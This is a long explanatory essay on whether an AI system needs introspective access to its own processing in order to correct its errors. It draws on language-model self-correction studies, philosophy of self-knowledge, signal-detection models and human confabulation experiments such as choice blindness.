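# Is introspective access necessary for an AI system to correct its own errors?

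## What self-correction and introspective access are

A system self-corrects when it replaces its own wrong output or behaviour with a better one, with or without outside help. It has introspective access when it can get information about its own internal processing by a route that is unavailable to an outside observer of its outputs. Self-correction may seem to depend on introspective access, because knowing how an error arose seems to help in fixing it.

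Human behavior casts doubt on the idea that self-correction requires introspective access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes an experiment in which shoppers explained why they chose a pair of stockings but overlooked the influence of its position, and denied that influence when the researchers suggested it. People with such poor insight into their own reasons still catch typing errors, retrace wrong turns and correct their arithmetic.

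The same question arises for AI systems, chiefly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Does a model need access to the internal processes that produced an error in order to correct it? *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) suggests that models able to monitor and control their internal processes may be able to correct mistakes reliably.

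### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *TokMem* (2025) describes how the model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. The software picks a token based on that prediction, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the pick is. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 runs.

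The network's activations are the numbers it computes during these runs. A user never sees them, but a researcher with access to the network can record and change them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and treated the difference as the model's internal pattern for "all caps".

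Many current models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube", while a model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose a coffee bean.

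*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the tokens in a model's written reasoning carry information from one run of the network to the next, and *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) compares this reasoning to a memory that the model writes and then reads back. But text can help a computation without describing everything that happened in the activations.

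A prompt, the text a user gives the model, changes the model's activations and therefore its reply, but not its weights. If a user points out a mistake, the model can use that remark for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation starts from the same weights without it. The correction lasts only if software saves a note and adds it to later prompts, or if the model is trained further. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts correction methods partly by whether they involve training: some rely on the model alone, some use outside resources such as a search engine, and some use fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples.

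### Four steps of correction

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 50, and a model has to work out how many remain. It writes 24 × 10 = 240, then 24 × 4 = 96, then 240 + 96 = 236, then 236 − 50 = 186. The right answer is 286. The error is in the third step, where the addition left out a carried 1 and gave 236 instead of 336.

Correcting this error can involve four steps:

- **Detection** is the discovery that something is wrong. A rough estimate is enough. Fourteen boxes of at least 20 pencils hold at least 280, so at least 230 must remain, and 186 is too few.
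- **Location** is finding the faulty step, here the line 240 + 96 = 236.
- **Repair** is putting 336 in place of 236 and carrying the change through to 286.
- **Prevention** is making the same error rarer in future, through practice, a habit of estimating first, or a calculator.

The estimate detects the error without showing where it lies. Research on human error has long made similar distinctions. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, cite a standard definition under which people have detected an error once they realise that something went wrong, even if they don't know what kind of error it was or what led to it. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* separates quick damage control from learning that prevents future errors.

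Locating an error also doesn't require knowing its cause. The wrong 236 could come from a forgotten carry or a miscopied digit, and redoing the addition removes the error in both cases. The cause seems to matter most for prevention, because a child who forgets to carry needs different practice from a child who copies badly.

A system can also skip steps when correcting an error. Jambon (1998), in *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective*, notes that a computer user does not always need to understand an error to press "undo". This is in slight tension with Jambon's more general view that recovery is meaningless unless the user can detect and understand the error. A model can similarly discard a whole calculation and start again without understanding what went wrong.

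Some evidence suggests that language models skip steps. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and measured detection and repair separately. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and repaired 29.1%. These are old models, and Li tested repair only on wrong solutions, so the figures don't show how many right answers the same request would have made wrong. Still, Claude 3 Haiku repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it was not working through the steps in order. Li suspects that it sometimes reached the right answer by solving the problem again.

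### Four sources of information about an error

An error signal is information that an output is wrong. The most obvious source is external feedback, such as a teacher marking an answer wrong, a program failing its test, or a search result contradicting the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, stress that improvement after external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. To test whether it can, researchers study intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has only the task and its own earlier output.

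Rereading is available even then. The pencil estimate is an example, since it uses nothing but the question and the written answer.

A system may also have an internal signal, which arises while it produces the output. Blavier and colleagues give the example of a typist who knows she has hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. The equivalent in a language model would be an activation pattern that differs between right and wrong answers.

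According to the research that Blavier and colleagues review, internal feedback catches only errors of execution, and people discover faulty plans through the outside world. Someone who absent-mindedly makes tea instead of coffee can notice that their actions don't match their intention. But someone who wrongly believes that water should be boiled before it goes into the coffee machine notices no mismatch, because they are doing what they planned. An internal signal is therefore useful to the extent that it is not affected by the fault it is supposed to catch.

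The most informative source would be an accurate report of the process that produced the error, such as "I forgot to carry the 1." This kind of report is enough to detect and locate the error, and it gives a clue to preventing others. But a report can be fluent and sincere yet false, which psychologists call confabulation, and a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether it is true.

People evidently manage without such reports much of the time. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, sorts what alerted people to them into three groups: something about the action itself, something about its outcome, or an obstacle that stopped them from continuing. A person can notice an error in any of these ways before having any idea of its cause.

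### Why rereading is not introspection

Few philosophers would call it introspection if you learned that you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process is not introspection if it yields knowledge of other people's minds in a similar way. By this condition, checking your own sum with an estimate is not introspection, because you could check a stranger's sum just as well. Nor is a model introspecting when it checks its own chain of thought, because a user or another model could check the same text.

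Aoki and colleagues use hunger to illustrate privileged access. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, whereas other people have to infer it from your face or your words. Under their two-part test for language models, a model has privileged access to a quantity if an observer who has only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, and the model can, because its internal states encode it.

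*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a less strict standard, counting a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. The causal path may run through the model's own text. In the paper's example, a Gemini model inferred from the style of its writing whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

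*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) replies with the example of an experimenter who measures a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person concludes that they have a fever, the conclusion is correct and their bodily state caused it, but they have not introspected. Song and colleagues also ran the sampling-temperature test on four models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, and they judged their own setting no better than other models did.

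The stricter standard works better for the question of correction. Under the looser one, a model that reread its written sum and inferred that it had forgotten to carry a digit would count as introspecting, so saying that correction needs introspection would mean almost the same as saying that correction needs checking.

When a language model rereads its own answer, however, it can draw on both the words and the activations it computed while producing them. Lindsey argues that some Claude models use these activations to distinguish words they had been about to produce from words that an experimenter had inserted into their reply. Rereading and introspection can therefore happen in the same run of the network, and the practical way to separate them is to test whether an outsider with the same text performs equally well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence for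 privileged access is mixed so far.

What the model has access to also matters. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, distinguish a model's knowledge of what it would do from its knowledge of the internal workings that make it do so. A model can correctly predict that it will answer 186 without knowing about the lost carry.

### Three claims, and what would refute them

The idea that correction needs self-knowledge can mean at least three things. The **strong claim** is that a system can correct an error only if it can accurately report the process that produced it. One clear case of correction without an accurate report would refute this claim.

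In a clean counterexample to the strong claim, the system must replace a wrong output with a better one, preferably not by luck. The best evidence that it lacked access to the cause of its error is a false report of that cause, since a system that said nothing might have been able to answer if asked. Suppose the model fixes the pencil sum and then explains that it had misread the number of boxes. If researchers can show that a mistake in the carry caused the error, the strong claim is false. They need to know the true cause independently, which is easiest when they planted it themselves.

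The **weak claim** is that a system can correct an error without external feedback only if it has an internal error signal that is partly independent of the process that produced the output. The system does not have to be able to report this signal.

Testing the weak claim takes more care, because errors can also disappear by chance. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and always replaces its first answer with a fresh one. It turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *p*(1 − *p*). These probabilities are equal, so overall accuracy stays the same on average even though some errors disappear. The claim is therefore only worth testing as a claim about net gains in accuracy.

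Stav and colleagues counted changes in both directions, and the results for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, show why both counts are needed. When the model reviewed its answers to logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, it changed 17.9% of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, which is about what blind replacement would produce.

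Even a net gain does not prove that there was an error signal. If the probability of success is *p* on the first attempt and a higher *q* on the second, accuracy rises by *q* − *p* even if nothing in the model registered an error. This could happen if the model reasons at greater length the second time. If models gained just as much when they never saw their first answer, that would be strong evidence against the weak claim. A fresh attempt does replace a wrong output with a better one, though a defender of the claim might object that this is not correction. Evidence for the claim would be a signal in the activations that changes the rate of correction when researchers alter it.

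The **usefulness claim** is that accurate introspective access makes correction more frequent, more precise or more lasting, although correction is possible without it. A single case cannot settle this because it doesn't show how the model would have done if its access had been different. Testing the claim requires comparing how often the system repairs errors, leaves right answers alone, and returns to old errors, with and without accurate access. If large enough trials found no difference on any of these measures, the claim would fail.

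Ideally, the comparison holds the model fixed and varies only the access, because a more capable model may both describe itself better and correct itself better for unrelated reasons. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison of roughly this form. Passing a model's written diagnosis of its error to the repair step nearly doubled the gain from self-correction for GPT-OSS, while smaller models struggled to use the diagnosis. But the diagnosis was of the written response, which any reader could have examined, so the result supports the value of a diagnosis without testing the value of introspective access.

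## Arguments that correction requires self-knowledge, and the replies

### Shoemaker's self-blind person

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave one of the best-known arguments that rational beings must know their own minds. He was arguing against the idea that introspection is a kind of inner sense, with which we perceive our beliefs much as we perceive tables. If so, a person could lack this sense, just as some people lack sight. Shoemaker called this imagined condition self-blindness. A self-blind person has the concept of belief but no introspective access to their own beliefs, as the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains. They could still work out what they believe by watching their own behaviour, as a friend might.

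Shoemaker argued that a rational person could not be self-blind. The seminar notes in MIT's *Rationalism* (2015) give a short version of one argument for this. With an unstated third step added, it goes like this:

1. A rational person's beliefs change in response to new experience, in a way that keeps them consistent.
2. Removing inconsistencies in a rational way requires knowing what one believes.
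3. A self-blind person does not know what they believe.
4. So a rational person cannot be self-blind.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Suppose you believe that the library is open and that its lights are on whenever it is open, but you arrive to find it dark. *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge* (Fricke 2018) quotes a passage in which Shoemaker says that noticing that these three statements clash is not enough. You must also be aware that you believe them, or at least that you have some reason to. Otherwise, the clash would presumably trouble you no more than an inconsistency in a novel.

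Fricke replies that this doesn't follow. The clash is a problem for you only if you hold the beliefs, but you may be able to recognise the problem without recognising that you hold them. Similarly, a figure is a circle only if all its points are equally far from the centre, yet you can recognise a circle by comparing it with a sample, without thinking about distances. Outside the library, it is enough to notice that there are good reasons to think it is open and good reasons to think it is shut, and those are thoughts about the library. Fricke also gives the example of someone who looks for a key in a drawer and finds that it isn't there. The person drops the old belief on seeing this, and any thought of "so I was wrong" comes after the correction.

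Shoemaker conceded that some revision is automatic, and relied instead on cases where a person has to investigate, for instance by running experiments to find out which belief is false. As the MIT notes present his argument, such behaviour makes sense only in light of the person's beliefs about their own beliefs. The University of Notre Dame guide describes a related argument. When it isn't obvious how new evidence should change your mind, you have to choose which arguments to evaluate, and the relevant ones depend on what you already believe.

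This argument is stronger, because organised investigation does seem to need a list of the assumptions in question. But the list can be written down. Fricke points out that scientists keep this sort of knowledge in notes and publications, which other people can read. Similarly, a language model can write its assumptions into its chain of thought and test them one by one, and rereading that text is not introspection. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (Kind, 2003) makes the corresponding objection to the argument about self-blindness. It argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge, although people can also get self-knowledge from the kind of evidence that others have. If so, step 3 is false.

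*Self-knowledge and the Paradox of Belief Revision* (2022) raises a puzzle that might support Shoemaker's case. If you believe that the library is open, any evidence that it is shut will strike you as misleading, and it is hard to see how you could then appreciate that the evidence should change your mind. One way out would be to treat your belief as only a belief, which might be false, and that would be self-knowledge. But the puzzle is much weaker if beliefs come in degrees. Someone who is 90% sure that the library is open can become 20% sure on seeing the dark windows, without thinking about their own state of mind.

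Even if Shoemaker's argument succeeds, it does not establish the strong claim, because it concerns knowledge of what one believes, while the strong claim requires an accurate report of the process that produced the error. You can know that you believed the library was open without knowing whether you misread the sign or remembered last year's hours. The argument also covers only people with normal human concepts. The Notre Dame guide suggests that introspective access might come with having the concept of belief, in which case the argument would not apply to creatures that have beliefs but lack that concept. Fricke thinks that cats and dogs revise their beliefs and probably have no self-knowledge.

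Shoemaker's work better supports the usefulness claim. Winokur (2022) quotes Shoemaker as saying that telling other people what we believe lets them correct the beliefs they know to be mistaken. If we first had to infer our beliefs from our own behaviour, it would usually be more efficient for them to do the inferring.

### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge's argument in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (Burge and Peacocke, 1996) is about a more demanding activity, critical reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* defines as reasoning in which one is aware of one's reasons as reasons. A juror who wonders whether he trusts a witness because of her evidence or her accent is reasoning critically, but one who simply becomes less sure when she contradicts herself need not be.

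Burge starts from the premise that people sometimes reason critically. To do so, they have to make judgments about their own beliefs and inferences, because nobody can weigh a reason without knowing which reason it is. In a passage quoted in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, he adds that if these judgments were not reasonable, reflecting on our beliefs could not make our reasoning more rational. But reflection does make it more rational, since it gives us some control over how we reason. Burge concludes that we are entitled to these judgments, meaning we may reasonably rely on them without first proving them accurate.

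This argument comes closer to the strong claim than anything in Shoemaker, because the reasons for a belief can be part of the process that produced it. If the juror's trust came from the accent, only a juror who knows that can criticise the actual source of the trust. But the argument covers only critical reasoning, and much correction is simpler, such as redoing a sum.

People may also be entitled to trust their own account of their reasons even when the account is false. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings were presumably sincere, and however critically they had examined the reasons they gave, they would have missed the one the experimenters found. Burge's argument therefore depends on how often people's judgments about their reasons are correct, which has to be tested by experiment.

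Another difficulty is that the kind of self-knowledge Burge considers most secure may not help with correction. Burge points to judgments that are true simply because someone makes them, such as "I am now thinking that water is wet." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the concern that such judgments tell a person too little about their reasons to keep them from simple logical errors.

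### Kornblith's reply

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) rejects the idea that beliefs need this kind of supervision. According to Tweedt's *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection* (2015), Kornblith compares a wasp, a bird and an adult human, and argues that they differ in their sensitivity to reasons, which doesn't require self-scrutiny. On this view, a creature can respond to evidence, and drop a belief that the evidence contradicts, using only first-order beliefs (beliefs about the world), without second-order beliefs (beliefs about its own beliefs).

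Kornblith also offers a regress argument. If we need second-order beliefs because our first-order beliefs may be inaccurate, we also need third-order beliefs to check the second-order ones, which may be inaccurate too, and so on without end. At some level a process has to work unchecked, and once we accept that, we lose the original reason for saying that first-order processes cannot.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every belief needs a reflective check, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that checks help. A proofreader makes mistakes, and nobody checks the proofreader's work, but proofreading still leaves a book with fewer errors.

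Kornblith responds to that idea by arguing that studies suggest reflection often leaves mistaken beliefs in place and gives us the false impression that we reached them reliably. His later essays are a little more favorable to reflection. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he calls reflection "a mixed bag" that sometimes improves our beliefs and sometimes makes them worse. Some reflective mechanisms act as "yes-men", raising our confidence in a belief without making it more reliable.

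Tweedt objects that *On Reflection* is itself an exercise in reflection. Readers who accept its arguments will think they now have a more accurate view of their own thinking, so in their case reflection has helped. Kornblith could answer that readers learn this from experiments on people in general, without introspecting. That seems right, but he would then concede that information about one's own errors is valuable when it comes from a good source.

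If first-order processes can replace a false belief with a true one, the strong claim that correction requires self-knowledge is false. The weaker claim that self-knowledge is useful for correction could still be true, since reflection may help in some cases even if it fails in others. Kornblith's argument does not explain when a fallible check is worth having.

### A model with two signals

Fleming and Daw (2017) give such an account in mathematical form in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. They consider a system that has to decide which of two equally likely states the world is in, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left (−1) or right (+1). The system receives a choice signal, which equals the true state plus random noise, and answers +1 if the signal is above zero and −1 otherwise. Its confidence is the probability that its answer is right, given the information it uses to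 judge the answer.

In what Fleming and Daw call a first-order model, the choice signal determines both the answer and the confidence. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A signal of *x* then makes +1 exp(2*x*) times as likely as −1. If the signal is 0.3, the system answers +1, which is exp(0.6), or about 1.82, times as likely as −1, so its confidence is 1.82/2.82, or about 0.65. The system always picks the answer its signal favours, so its confidence can never fall below one half. This means it can be unsure of an answer but can never judge that answer to be probably wrong.

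In a second-order model, the system judges its answer with a confidence signal that is at least partly separate from the choice signal. Suppose the confidence signal also has a noise of 1, independent of the noise in the choice signal, and its value is −1.2. This signal alone gives odds of +1 of exp(−2.4), or about 0.09 to 1. But the system also uses its answer of +1 as evidence. A system with this much noise answers +1 about 84% of the time when the truth is +1 and about 16% of the time when the truth is −1, a ratio of 5.3. Multiplying 0.09 by 5.3 gives odds of about 0.48 to 1, or a confidence of about 0.32 in the answer. Because this is below one half, the system has detected a probable error and should switch to −1.

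In this second calculation, the system judges its answer using a separate observation of the world, the answer itself, and a general idea of how reliable its answers are. It does not use the value 0.3. An onlooker could do the same calculation, and Fleming and Daw introduce it with two people, one who makes decisions and one who rates them. A system that worked like this could correct its answer without knowing why it had answered +1.

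The example also shows what more access would be worth. Suppose that the system changes its answer whenever its confidence is below one half. Its long-run accuracy then depends on what it can use to judge the answer:

| Information used to judge the answer | Confidence in the example | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice signal only | 0.65 | 84.1% |
| Confidence signal and the answer given | 0.32 | 90.3% |
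| Both signals | 0.14 | 92.1% |

With the confidence signal and the answer, the system catches about 57% of its errors and makes about 3% of its right answers wrong. If it can also read the exact value of its choice signal, a simple form of introspective access, it gains a little under two more percentage points. In this toy model, introspective access helps but is not necessary for correction, and most of the improvement comes from a second source of evidence.

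These figures also provide a reply to the regress argument, insofar as it might seem to make checking pointless. The confidence signal is exactly as noisy as the choice signal, and nothing checks it, yet accuracy rises by six points. A fallible check is useful if it tends to fail on different occasions from the process it checks.

The benefit disappears without that independence. In simulations, Fleming and Daw held the system's accuracy at about 84% while varying the noise in the confidence signal and its correlation with the choice signal. The system detected the most errors when the confidence signal was precise, and none when the two signals were identical. Kornblith's yes-men resemble that last case, as does the mistake with the coffee machine, where the plan and any check on it rest on the same false belief.

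The model supports the weak claim well, but only if the system's first answer is already the best one it could give from its choice signal. In that case, reconsidering the signal cannot raise accuracy. Real systems may use their evidence badly the first time, and then a longer second attempt can raise accuracy without any independent error signal. The evidence used to reconsider an answer can also come from outside the system. Fleming and Daw include a model that detects errors using evidence about the world that continues to arrive after the choice.

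Fleming and Daw's second-order model predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after making a choice than before, because they lack full access to the signal behind the choice and making it gives them new information. Other researchers have tested this. In one experiment that Fleming and Daw discuss, participants decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments that found a similar benefit when people had information about their own response. People seem to learn about their own decisions partly by observing what they did, as they do with other people's decisions.

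Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, have since tested the second-order model in language models.

### The good regulator theorem

A different argument for self-knowledge starts from control theory. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A system that corrects its own errors regulates itself, so one might conclude that it must contain a model of itself, and that this model is a kind of self-knowledge.

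The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of another system. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this with entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

For example, a thermostat might control a heater in a room that is sometimes cold and sometimes warm. Turning the heater on makes the cold room comfortable, and leaving it off keeps the warm room comfortable. A thermostat that always does this produces a single outcome, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it instead turned the heater on at random, half the time, when the room was cold, the room would sometimes be comfortable and sometimes cold, and the entropy would be higher.

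The proof generalises this example. Suppose a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could make the outcomes more predictable by shifting towards whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't yet as good as possible. The best regulators' actions in a given state therefore all lead to the same outcome. A regulator like this can drop all but one of those actions without changing the outcome, so the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one action for each state.

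In the theorem, "model" means only that rule, which assigns an action to each state. The thermostat's model of the room is the rule "on when cold, off when warm". The thermostat doesn't have to contain a description of the room or be able to report the rule. The rule can even assign the same action to every state, if that action always leads to the same outcome.

An autocorrect program that replaces "teh" with "the" is a model of typing errors in this sense. It matches each error with a repair, but it contains no information about why the typist hit the keys in the wrong order, and it cannot answer questions about how it works. The same could be true of a circuit in a language model that turns one pattern of activations into a better one.

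So the theorem doesn't support the strong claim. It is closer to the weak claim, because a regulator whose actions must differ from state to state needs some information about the state. For a self-correcting system, that means information about its errors. But the theorem doesn't specify whether this information comes from inside or outside the system. It also describes only the simplest of the best regulators, whereas people and language models correct themselves imperfectly. Finally, entropy measures only how predictable an outcome is, so a regulator that reliably kept the room freezing would count as perfectly good.

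### Self-improving agents

Preventing errors might seem to need more self-knowledge than repairing them, because a learner has to decide what to practise. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, make a similar argument about AI agents, which are language models that use tools and memory to carry out multi-step tasks. They argue that agents cannot keep improving without "intrinsic metacognitive learning", the ability to evaluate and adapt their own learning. An agent with this ability would assess what it can do, plan what to learn and how, and then judge whether the plan had worked.

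Liu and van der Schaar start from the limits of training routines that people design in advance. In STaR, a 2022 method, a model attempts problems, and the routine trains it further on the written reasoning that led to correct answers. This works where someone knows the answers, but the agent may later face tasks where nobody does. A fixed routine can also become less effective as the agent improves, for instance if its ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to judge its own solutions. People could redesign the routine each time this happens, but that would be slow. Liu and van der Schaar conclude that agents must do at least some of the redesigning themselves.

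None of these premises mentions self-report, and the definition of "intrinsic" doesn't require it. In a footnote, Liu and van der Schaar explain that a process is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning. An agent that chose its next exercises by reading a table of its past scores would qualify, even though it would have no information about itself that an outside observer lacked.

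Liu and van der Schaar do warn, however, that hallucinations and faulty reflection can undermine an agent's assessment of itself, and therefore its ability to improve how it learns. This is plausible, since an agent that wrongly believes it has mastered long division will not practise it. But the agent needs to know how well it divides, which anyone could learn from test results. It doesn't need to know which internal process makes it fail, although that knowledge might help it choose a better exercise. Liu and van der Schaar also note that people systematically misjudge their own learning, but people still learn.

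Liu and van der Schaar's most persuasive example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager stores each skill it learns as a short program and proposes its next task based on what it can already do. It outperformed agents that followed a fixed plan, including one with a curriculum that an expert had designed. Liu and van der Schaar treat Voyager's record of its abilities as metacognitive knowledge, but the record is a library of programs that any programmer could read.

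The case therefore supports a version of the usefulness claim in which accurate information about oneself helps, whatever its source. Liu and van der Schaar's worry about agents that solve problems better than they judge solutions is closer to the weak claim, because such agents lack a good error signal. The evidence for either claim is thin. Liu and van der Schaar compare three early systems that differ in many other ways, and they say that their hypothesis needs rigorous study. They also don't want agents to have sole control, since an agent might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values.

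A more direct test would start with identical agents. Some would choose their exercises using their own judgment of their weaknesses, and others would use test scores compiled by an outsider. If the agents using the scores improved just as fast, introspective access would have added nothing.

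## Experiments on how people explain their own choices

### Reasons that people infer

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several experiments, including one in which 52 shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but denied that position had influenced their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their actions by judging what would plausibly make someone act that way, using theories they share with other people, rather than by observing what went on in their own minds. Shoppers cite sheerness because it is a more sensible reason to like a pair of stockings than its position on a table.

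Nisbett and Wilson also retell an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some of them another cue, a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew did not help. All of these people credited the useless cue and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

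Maier's participants found a solution after a failed approach without knowing what had helped them, which shows that people can improve their performance while misdescribing how they did it. This doesn't refute the strong claim, because that claim is about what caused an error, not what led to its solution.

Researchers can test whether people observe their reasons or infer them by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long job application and judge the applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then estimated how much each detail had affected their judgments. Observers who had not seen the application estimated how such details would affect their own judgments. The table shows how closely the readers' reports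 correlated with the details' actual effects and with the observers' guesses, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Judgment | Match with actual effects | Match with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. The readers were mostly wrong about what had influenced their other three judgments, and they made the same errors as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same theories about what influences such judgments. They propose that people count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than an outsider given a general description of the situation. Aoki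 and colleagues' test of privileged access in language models follows similar logic.

### Objections to the comparison with observers

Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that this comparison confounds access with inference. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A driver may remember braking because the light turned red, and a passer-by can guess that reason. The result for intelligence therefore cannot show whether subjects had access to their reasons or inferred them.

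The other three judgments are harder to explain away, because readers who had observed the real influences would not have made the observers' mistakes. But each reader saw only one version of the application, so the researchers could measure only the average effect of the spilled coffee, not its effect on any one person. A reader might have known that she, unlike most people, didn't mind the coffee, and the averages would have hidden this. Other critics reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons.

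Adair and Spinner suspect that participants were responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Wilson later conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

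*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its causes. Position may have caused the shoppers' decisions without being part of their deliberation. If so, their failure to report it is little evidence that they couldn't observe their deliberation.

That seems right, but hidden causes still matter for correction. A shopper who wants to stop favouring whatever is on the right needs to know that she does so. Nisbett and Wilson themselves say that people would try to overcome position effects if they were aware of them. This amounts to the usefulness claim, at least for preventing errors, but they assert it without testing it.

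### Split-brain patients

Researchers can more easily show that an explanation is false when they control what the speaker knows. Surgeons have treated some cases of severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech, and after this operation it may not receive visual information that reached only the right half.

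In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

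This is unusually clear evidence of confabulation because the researchers had planted the real cause. It is weaker evidence about other people, because few patients have had the operation, their epilepsy may have affected their brains long before it, and this patient lacked information that a healthy speaker might have had. His case shows that someone can fluently fill a gap in self-knowledge, but it doesn't show how often healthy people have such gaps. His choice also needed no correction, since a shovel does go with snow.

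### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no experimental programme was then continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although their article was famous. Hall and Johansson's group had developed a new method to fill this gap.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

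People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who later said they had noticed and could pick out the swapped photograph, along with less certain cases, raised the total to no more than 26%. The detection rate was much the same for similar and dissimilar pairs of faces. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

People's explanations for swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the swapped face had. One person who had picked a blonde woman gave the other woman's dark hair as the reason. But others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn, so some memory of the original could survive an unnoticed swap.

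This method avoids the problem with averages because the researchers can catch an individual giving a reason that cannot be true of the original choice. It does not show that people's ordinary explanations are equally false. The two kinds of explanation would have similar wording if people invented both, but also if people described whichever face they were looking at.

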